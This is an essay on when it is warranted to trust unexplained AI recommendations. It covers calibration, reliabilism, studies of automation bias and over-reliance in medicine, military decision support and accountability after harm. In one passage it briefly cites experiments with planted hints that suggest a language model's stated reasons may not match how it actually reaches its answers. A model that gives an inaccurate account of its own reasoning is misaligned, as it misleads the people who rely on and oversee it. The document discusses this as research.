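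According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the official American air quality index with another company's black-box model during the California wildfires of 2018. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. Thousands of accurate readings on ordinary days would be little evidence of a model's accuracy during a week of heavy smoke.

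Tests on clean data can also miss errors that people make when they enter a case. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, and which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of these, independently of one another, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes will not change the result, but Rudin reports that some have determined decisions about bail. A track record based on corrected forms would measure how well the model performs, but not how often data-entry mistakes change its results.

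### A good average with bad exceptions

The hospital now checks 1,000 past recommendations and finds that 900 were correct, a record of 90 per cent. Suppose 900 of the patients had common conditions and 100 had rare ones:

| Patients | Number | Correct recommendations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Rare conditions | 100 | 27 | 27% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

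A fault as simple as the screen displaying "stay" for every patient would produce exactly these figures if 27 of the patients with common conditions and 73 of those with rare ones deteriorated.

A doctor who knew about the problem could ignore the system for rare conditions. Because there are only two labels, the doctor could also do the opposite of what the system recommended and be right for 73 of these 100 patients. A doctor who knew only the 90 per cent figure would have no reason to treat these patients differently. The hospital can break the system's record down by condition without understanding the model, but someone has to think of the right groups. Few people would look separately at patients with abnormal tests who stayed on ward C after the specialist team left, unless they already suspected that the ward was a driver.

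Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of a person who sees a computer. The person is using visual perception, but also visual perception in good conditions, and visual perception in good conditions at that exact place and time. Similarly, a recommendation about a rare condition comes from a process that is 90 per cent reliable and also from one that is 27 per cent reliable, and reliabilism needs a further rule to decide which figure counts.

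In *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson examine a proposal to choose the relevant type by statistical means. They prove that it either gives no definite answer or makes reliability the same thing as truth. The latter could happen if the type became so narrow that it contained only one case, because its reliability would then be 100 per cent if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. In much the same way, the student Karl in Dawid's example ended up as the only member of his reference class.

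In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman considers an AI system that is reliable over a substantial range of cases but unreliable over all possible inputs. He argues that reliability should be measured over a restricted range. That seems sensible, since the hospital's network will never need to score impossible inputs, such as a patient aged 400. But the hospital must then decide on the range in advance and have a way to notice when a patient falls outside it.

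*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) raises a related worry about luck. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may be right, but few philosophers would say that they know the time. According to the paper, a reliable model that depends on the wrong features also involves luck, but in that case the luck is part of the process itself. For a doctor, whether the luck will last matters more than whether a true belief counts as knowledge. In the pneumonia data, the link between asthma and survival would have lasted only as long as hospitals kept sending asthmatic patients to intensive care.

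A system with a good average may also be unfair. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates epistemic justification, which concerns reliability, from moral justification, which also concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. It treats reliability as something like a precondition for moral justification. If most of the 100 patients with rare conditions belonged to one ethnic minority, the hospital would have to answer for the 27 per cent even if no other system had a better overall record.

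### What the record measured

Even if a track record covers the right patients, it may measure the wrong thing. If the supplier defined the label as "doctors transferred this patient", an accuracy of 90 per cent means that the system matched past doctors' decisions in 90 per cent of cases, whether or not those decisions were right.

Hatherley and colleagues object that the argument for accuracy rests on the assumption that more accurate systems make patients healthier. Patients' health also depends on how clinicians respond and on practical matters such as what insurers will pay for. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a black box identifies 90 of every 100 patients who would deteriorate, but doctors act on 60 per cent of its warnings because they cannot tell which ones are sound. They reach 54 patients. If a readable system identifies only 80, but doctors act on 75 per cent of its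 warnings, they reach 60. Hatherley and colleagues show that a less accurate system could help more patients, but not that this is common.

They also cite a study by Carrie Cai and colleagues in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas of an image. One explained that the tool did not have to be very accurate because the pathologist would look anyway. A false alarm does little harm in that role. A missed area could be more serious, particularly if pathologists began to look only where the tool pointed.

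Defenders of track records can accept all this and ask for a better record. Researchers could compare patient outcomes in wards that use the system with outcomes in wards that do not. This would test the doctors and the system together, as a drug trial tests a treatment in actual patients. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) develops computational reliabilism in this direction. It treats complementarity, which means that a person and a system together do better than either alone, as one indicator that their joint decisions are reliable. It also describes reliability as giving only defeasible reasons, which further information can override. On this view, a good record entitles the doctor to take the 0.73 into account, but the doctor need not transfer a patient who is obviously recovering.

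### Are human experts any different?

Doctors also act on the advice of colleagues whose reasoning they cannot inspect. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three co-authors suspect that critics of opaque systems apply a double standard. People are often mistaken about why they made a decision and invent plausible reasons afterwards. Requiring software to reveal its inner workings would therefore demand more than human experts can provide.

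Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that the same degree of transparency is therefore enough for AI. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are similar from one person to the next, while AI systems change quickly and differ in data, design and goals. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do. His example of discrimination is closer to the decisions discussed here. Human prejudice takes predictable forms, but a system may discriminate in new ways that people don't know to look for. Zerilli and his co-authors had replied to an earlier version of this concern that bias is not unique to machines, and that compulsory software updates could do for them what continuing education does for professionals.

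Hill is more convincing about AI systems in general than about a single classifier. The hospital's network has fixed parameters and can score thousands of test patients in minutes, so in some ways it is easier to test than a consultant. But doctors have long experience of how human experts fail. A consultant who is right about 97 per cent of common cases would probably notice when a rare one was beyond her expertise and say so. The same record does not justify expecting this of a classifier, so the hospital would have to test separately whether the classifier's scores become less confident for rare conditions.

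Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, treats humans, like deep networks, as systems too complex to follow. He argues that ordinary reasons, stated as beliefs and goals, can often justify a decision if they match how the decision maker behaves. A consultant's reasons can therefore be useful even when they are partly invented. If she says that low blood pressure worries her, the night doctor can ask whether a normal reading would change her mind, and can expect her to give similar advice about the next patient. The ward computer gives no reasons, and the experiments with planted hints suggest that a language model's stated reasons may not match how it behaves.

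### Facts the system does not have

Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, partly because it is hard to combine their output with information outside the database. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and she suspects that many do not know this. Even a judge who knows it has no clear way to work out how far an unusually violent offence should change the estimate.

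The night doctor had the same difficulty with a nurse's report of confusion, which the score might already include. A calculation shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the confused patient is the second one, whose score of 0.27 is below the cut-off, and that, among patients with the same record, confusion is twice as common in those who go on to deteriorate as in those who do not. If the system does not already use confusion, the doctor should double the odds:

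0.27 / 0.73 ≈ 0.37, and 2 × 0.37 = 0.74

Odds of 0.74 correspond to a probability of about 0.43, so the patient should move to intensive care. If the system already accounts for the patient's confusion, the probability remains 0.27 and the patient should stay. Even perfect calibration would not show which of these is correct.

A list of the system's inputs would show whether the score already includes a new fact, without anyone opening the black box, and courts could tell judges what COMPAS leaves out. The list helps less when the new fact overlaps with something already in the score. A patient's confusion may result from low oxygen, for example, and if the system uses the oxygen reading, doubling the odds because of the confusion would be too large an adjustment. Rudin's objection is therefore strongest for users, including most doctors, who regularly learn facts that are related to the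 inputs but not among them.

Her other main point is that even a single error could be too many in a high-stakes decision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* explains that the field developed for tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements, where a mistake does little harm. Taken literally, a standard of no errors would rule out doctors as well. If a black box missed 2 patients in 100 and the best alternative missed 4, a hospital that refused to use the black box would miss two more in every 100. Rudin answers that this choice rarely arises, because she has yet to encounter a high-stakes application that needed a black box, though much of the AI literature assumes that readable models are less accurate.

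### Options that nobody can check

The hospital could in principle collect the record it needed. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that nobody can collect such a record for some military options. Armies largely judge AI by whether it is accurate under the conditions in which they expect to use it. Pfaff thinks this works for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles. The operator may be uncertain at the time, but someone can check the identification later, and engineers can retrain the model if it was wrong.

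Pfaff argues that the same standard fails for plans, predictions of what an enemy will do, and assessments of what it intends. Commanders cannot know beforehand whether these are right, and may still disagree about them afterwards. A failed plan may have been the best available, and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution.

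Probasco and colleagues cite research that found that few tactical or operational military models had ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A model can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the laws of motion are well understood. Weather also follows known laws, and forecasters measure it constantly, but their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. Human conflict is harder to observe and less well understood. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, just as a million past coin tosses do not help predict the next one.

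Pfaff treats plans and predictions together, but they differ in how far people can test them:

| Option | Can anyone check a single case? | Can a track record develop? |
|---|---|---|
| "This vehicle is a tank" | Yes, by inspecting it | Yes |
| "The enemy will cross the river by Friday" | Yes, on Saturday | Slowly, from similar campaigns |
| "Transfer this patient" | No, because the alternative never happens | Yes, by comparing many similar patients |
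| "The enemy intends to negotiate" | Often not, even afterwards | Barely |
| "Attack at dawn" | No, because the alternative never happens | Barely, because few battles are alike |

A prediction about the river is as testable as a weather forecast if it names an event and a date. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether he should go to war with the Persians. The oracle answered that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost, destroying his own empire. The prediction was so vague that it would have come true whether he won or lost.

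A hospital can estimate what would have happened if it had ignored advice to transfer a patient by randomly choosing which borderline patients to transfer, but a commander cannot repeat a battle to compare options. Broad systems built on language models are even harder to test. Probasco and colleagues describe products that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to vehicles. A good record on one of these tasks is little evidence about the others. An operator who talks to a single helpful assistant may easily forget this.

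Pfaff instead proposes judging the "fit" of the whole arrangement of people, models and data. In every cycle of decisions, commanders would assess whether it presents the relevant information clearly, produces plausible explanations and revises them when events contradict them. He compares this to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive.

This is useful advice for a staff that makes many small decisions and quickly sees the results. But a predator that misses can hunt again, while a government considering a pre-emptive strike may have only one chance. Commanders also need some results to judge whether a system is adapting well, so fit does not entirely replace a track record. Pfaff's argument is strongest as a warning that success in identifying vehicles does not justify confidence in an assessment of enemy intent, even if the same supplier provides both.

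### When trust is warranted

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to a particular "contract", meaning a specified behaviour in a specified context. For the ward, the contract might be that the system will flag at least 95 of every 100 patients who would deteriorate without a transfer. A doctor could reasonably trust the system to do this without trusting it to choose who gets the last free bed. Trust also requires risk, so someone with nothing to lose from a wrong answer is not trusting the system.

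Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways to earn trust. Intrinsic trust arises when users understand how a system reasons and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning, which a black box prevents. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, through expert opinion, results in use or tests. It is only as good as the evaluation behind it, which has to meet three conditions:

- The test cases must be accurately labelled and represent the cases to come.
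- Any change in conditions since the test must be negligible.
- The measure of success must correspond to the contract.

If the contract were to protect patients with rare illnesses, the 90 per cent record would fail the last condition, however many patients the hospital checked. Patients cannot be expected to discover this themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes a model's developers and the authorities that use it responsible for showing that the model is reliable, because this takes statistical and technical expertise.

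Users also need to know which cases the system gets right. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time. If users learn from an explanation that the model is usually right about a certain group of people, they can trust it for that group, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. The night doctor's trust in the 90 per cent system could likewise have been warranted for common conditions, but only after the doctor learned that rare ones were the exception.

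Finally, trust is warranted only if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a well-designed screen. Companies with large budgets may produce both better screens and better models, so doctors who trust the better-looking system will often be right. But their trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model became worse. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust before and after deliberately changing the model's quality. A hospital could do this safely in a training exercise with past cases. If the doctors trusted the worse version just as much, their trust would be unwarranted even if the system on the ward was excellent.

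## How do people respond to options they cannot check?

To judge whether its doctors' trust in a system is warranted, a hospital first has to measure how they respond to it, and the simplest way is to ask them. Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, had 320 online participants rate imaginary decisions about meal plans and prison sentences. People reported more trust when the decision used a readable model than when it used a black box, but nobody had to act on a recommendation. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, draws on earlier research to distinguish between asking people whether they trust a machine's output and asking whether they would follow its advice, but neither question measures what people do when they are shown a real option.

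### Measuring reliance

Researchers who want to observe reliance often record a person's answer before and after the advice. For numerical estimates, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, *m* is the system's and u₂ is the person's final one. Suppose the night doctor first puts the patient's risk at 0.40, then reads the system's estimate of 0.73 and settles on 0.62. The weight of advice is 0.22 / 0.33, or about 0.67. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the system, 0.5 if the doctor averaged the two estimates and 1 if the doctor adopted the system's figure. The formula does not include the correct answer, so even a weight of 1 does not show whether the doctor was wise to follow the system.

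When the correct answer is known, researchers can count four outcomes. Over-reliance is following options that are wrong, and under-reliance is refusing options that are right. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 proposals to transfer a patient or keep them on the ward, and 90 of the proposals are right:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right options followed | 90 | 80 |
| Right options refused | 0 | 10 |
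| Wrong options followed | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong options refused | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the system | 90% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 100 | 80 |

Doctor A makes no mistakes, while Doctor B makes 20 and would have made only 10 by always following the system. A manager who saw only how often each doctor agreed with the system could not tell them apart.

Agreement with the system does not even prove that a doctor looked at the screen. A third doctor who never looks at it, but is also right for 90 patients in 100, will agree with the system on 82 of them if the two err independently. Both will be right for 81 patients and both wrong for 1.

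*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often physicians made the same mistake as an AI assistant. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant ran in every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8 per cent of the time if they could not see it and 55.8 per cent if they could. Only the 17-percentage-point difference could be an effect of the display, and the study was too small to rule out chance. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

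If researchers record a person's answer before showing them the system's, they can set aside the cases where the two already agreed. They can then calculate how often people replace a wrong answer with correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both rates for 46 physicians who answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They adopted correct advice in 64.3 per cent of the cases where their first answer was wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6 per cent of the cases where their first answer was correct. The physicians therefore relied on the model too little in some cases and too much in others.

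### Do people decide better with a system than without one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual performance. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. If performance follows a bell curve, this puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74 per cent of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured outcome would have done better to use whichever of the two performed better alone.

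The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single earlier study, in which the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Always choosing the right answer of the two |
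|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows how often either people or the AI, or both, would be right if their errors were independent. People came close to this limit with the birds but not with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI. Two tasks are too few to prove this, but it is plausible, since someone who judges 55 per cent of reviews correctly is barely better than chance and has little basis for correcting a system that judges 73 per cent correctly.

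Most of these experiments used systems other than generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the figures. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews found the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments. The individual results vary so much that a hospital could not use either average to predict what would happen on its own wards.

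### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, presents an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

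When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, a loss of almost half their accuracy on images they could normally read.

The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but this was weak evidence of reliability. By the previous section's calculation for clean track records, it is compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent, and 30 per cent of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists may have inferred too much from a short record, or they may have looked less carefully once they had a plausible answer. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

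Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. This randomised trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

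Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if those errors did not affect the other cases, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

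The paper goes too far in attributing the whole difference to automation bias. Physicians who ignored every flawed recommendation would still have missed the help that the comparison group received from correct ones. A group with no recommendations would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled and how much from being left without help. The trial does show that errors in the advice lead to worse results, even for trained physicians who are free not to read it.

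### Do explanations help people catch errors?

If people follow wrong advice because they can't see what it is based on, an explanation that reveals a poor basis should help. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their university describes the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith). The clinicians were shown a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease while diagnosing patients who had acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them also saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

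The clinicians were correct about 73 per cent of the time without a model. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also deliberately trained biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times the gain from the accurate model without explanations. The heat maps used as explanations did not undo this loss, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in the oldest patients.

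A clinician would have had to notice that the map highlighted bone, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model. A plain warning that the model gave high pneumonia scores to everyone over 80 might have worked better, but someone would have had to discover the fault first.

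Showing people exactly how a model works can also fail. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. In the first experiment, some participants also saw the model's formula, while for others the model was a black box. The formula used either two of the facts or all eight.

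Participants who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it in a practical sense. They also said they were more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-fact black box, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than that group's were. The last test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than those who could not.

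A likely reason is that the formula distracted them from the apartment. When people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the formula were also better at correcting it in an experiment where they wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. Asking for a first answer, which the best measures of reliance require, may therefore make people more careful in studies than they would be at work.

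The evidence on language models is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with images. Some worked unaided, and the others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the unaided group, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

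Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but another of their results is evidence against this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain output. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75 per cent without it. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, but GPT-4 made only four or five wrong diagnoses in each of these two formats, which is too few to be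 sure.

The ranked list had a worse effect. When its top diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80 per cent of the time. Doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind, so one might have expected the list to have a better effect.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which heat maps did little to help neurosurgeons judge brain scans. The 35 neurosurgeons judged 82.5 per cent of scans correctly on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

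The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues also disagree about explanations. In 2024 they found no significant effect. In 2026 they found that AI helped people more in experiments that provided explanations. They treat this result as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Even if it is right, it concerns average performance, and an explanation can raise the average while making people worse at resisting the AI's errors.

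The 46 physicians who answered questions before and after seeing a language model's advice show how. When the advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted right advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without one. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent. The advice with citations may have differed in other ways too. If the citations did cause the change, their value depends on how often the model is right when it and the physician disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 patients and one of them is always right:

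| Cases in which the model is right | Correct decisions without citations | Correct decisions with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 46 | 69 |
| 30 of 100 | 75 | 48 |

The break-even point is 57 cases in 100. Citations that made physicians easier to persuade would help those who are usually wrong when they disagree with the model and harm those who are usually right. A hospital that tested the citations only with a good model would not detect this harm, only the benefit.

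### When people refuse good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a system after seeing it make a mistake, even when the alternative makes more mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described it in the 2010s. Because of their finding, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the two oddest apartments last in their experiment, so that a visible error would not affect how people treated the other predictions. They also cite a finding by Logg that seems to conflict with algorithm aversion. When people knew nothing about the quality of a prediction, they followed it more closely if it appeared to come from an algorithm rather than a person. Both findings can be true if people start with high expectations of algorithms but quickly lose trust in them after seeing a mistake.

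Losing some trust in a system after an error is reasonable, particularly when its record is short. But if the system has been right about 299 patients and wrong about one, a doctor who abandons it for a less accurate method is overreacting. The doctor may remember that one patient much more vividly than the cases in which the system was right and the doctor would have been wrong.

People can also reject good advice from a model they haven't seen make an error. On ordinary apartments, participants with the model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done better still, on average, by copying its predictions. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the model was badly wrong, and people who had it did worse than people who didn't. Participants adjusted the predictions too much when the model was accurate and too little when it wasn't. Raising or lowering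 their overall trust in the model would have improved one kind of estimate and worsened the other.

A 2024 trial found little benefit from giving physicians a capable language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial recruited 50 physicians with training in family, internal or emergency medicine. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent among physicians with access to the model and 74 per cent among those with only conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Some physicians may have under-relied on the model by rejecting good answers. Others may have asked the wrong questions and never received good answers, which would not be under-reliance.

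### What changes how far people rely on a system

Displayed confidence influences people less than designers might hope. It made no significant difference in the 2024 pooled results, and Warren and colleagues found only a small difference in how accurate people thought high-confidence and low-confidence answers were. A confidence figure can help only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and the reader acts on it.

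Expertise offers some protection against wrong suggestions, but it also reduces what people can gain. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. The physicians with the most to gain from the night doctor's system may therefore be the least able to notice when it fails.

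The cost of dissent can make a doctor follow an option that they believe is wrong. Suppose the system proposes a transfer. After examining the patient, the doctor puts the probability of deterioration at p. With the losses used earlier, 2 for a missed deterioration and 1 for a needless transfer, keeping the patient on the ward is better if p is below 1/3. Now suppose that the doctor counts the telephone call and written justification needed for a refusal as a loss of 0.2. The doctor will refuse only if

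2p + 0.2 < 1 − p, or p < 0.27

Patients whose risk the doctor puts between 0.27 and 0.33 will move to intensive care, although the doctor thinks they should stay. In the hospital's records, this would look like trust in the system. Better explanations would not change the outcome, because the doctor already disagrees with the option. The hospital would have to make refusing the option easier, or make following it just as much work.

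Workload could have a similar effect by limiting the time for checking. If the system produced 20 options in a night and the doctor needed 10 minutes to check each one, checking would take more than three hours. The doctor would have to skip some without knowing which were safe to skip. The trial in Pakistan allowed 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each, with no other patients waiting. It did not vary the time, so it did not measure how much over-reliance would increase if doctors worked faster. Advice can also take extra time, as in the Spanish simulation, where consultations lasted 10.7 per cent longer when physicians could see the assistant's suggestions.

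### Volunteers, professionals and real patients

The people in these experiments differ greatly in what they know and what they stand to lose. In the first apartment experiment, online workers received $2.50 however good their estimates were. The radiologists and physicians had professional skills, but no patient was harmed if they followed a wrong suggestion. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the type of participant made no significant difference, but in their 2026 review, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

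Real stakes could increase or decrease reliance on the advice. A doctor responsible for an actual patient has a stronger reason to check it, but also has more patients to see and may have to defend rejecting it if the patient deteriorates. Experiments with written cases remove these pressures, so it is hard to say whether their results exaggerate or understate over-reliance.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, in which some physicians had a language model's report on the patient and others did not. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which group had written them, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the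 model's assessments.

The similarity of the notes is good evidence against wholesale copying, and more reassuring than the laboratory results. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had barely read the reports, or if the reports mostly contained what the physicians would have written anyway. To find out whether physicians under real pressure resist bad advice, researchers would have to look at the cases where the report was wrong.

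There is less evidence about soldiers. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few American military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust between people and machines directly. Most tried to make the systems more transparent or reliable. The paper called for experiments under operational conditions and for research on how mental workload affects trust. It also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States, and an earlier study of attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive. Neither result predicts whether an officer of either country would reject a wrong classification when tired and under pressure from a superior.

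## Who is accountable when an unexplained option is followed?

On a Saturday night, the ward computer displays "Stay, 0.27" for a patient with an abnormal blood test. As in the earlier weekend example, the score is too low because the record lists a specialist team that is off duty. The doctor does not know that the score depends on the team and leaves the patient on the ward. The patient dies before morning.

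The doctor made the final decision. Months earlier, managers had bought the system and approved the cut-off, the supplier's engineers had fitted the function, and an administrator had designed a list of teams with no way to mark weekends. All of them could truthfully tell the family they did not know this score was wrong.

### Who answers, and to whom

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability in 2007 as a relation between an actor, who has to answer, and a forum, which can question and judge the actor. Saying that "the hospital is accountable" therefore leaves out most of what the family needs to know. A fuller answer might look like this:

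| Who answers | To whom | For what | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | Senior colleagues, the medical regulator | Examining the patient and following the option | Retraining, loss of licence |
| The administrator | The hospital's managers | Keeping the list of teams accurate | A warning, a new procedure |
| The managers | The board, the family | Buying the system, approving the cut-off, staffing weekends | Dismissal, compensation |
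| The supplier | The hospital, the safety regulator | Testing the system and telling users what it depends on | Loss of the contract, a recall |

Several rows can apply at once, and an answer from the doctor does not excuse the supplier from giving one. If the hospital published a full account of the death but let nobody question it, the family would have information without accountability.

Outsiders can rarely work out who did what in a large organisation, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Bovens describes several ways round it. The organisation can answer as a single body, the person at the top can answer for everyone below, or each member can answer for their own part. The family might prefer to question the hospital's director, because they would not first have to find out who designed the list of teams. But a director who arrived last week may have done nothing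 wrong, and replacing the director would not change the list.

Accountability, the duty to answer for a decision, is easy to confuse with causal responsibility, blame and liability. The administrator's list partly caused the death, even if every hospital designs its lists that way. Blame requires that a person did something wrong without an adequate excuse. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on companies whose employees were all careful. The doctor could meet the duty to answer without incurring blame if reviewers asked for an explanation and accepted it.

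A death does not show that the decision was wrong either. On a weekday, when the score of 0.27 is calibrated, the expected loss is 0.54 for keeping the patient on the ward and 0.73 for a transfer, with the same losses as before. The doctor should therefore keep the patient on the ward, although 27 in 100 such patients will deteriorate. If the screen shows the same score on Saturday but the real risk is 0.73, the expected losses are 1.46 for staying and 0.27 for a transfer, so keeping the patient on the ward is the wrong decision.

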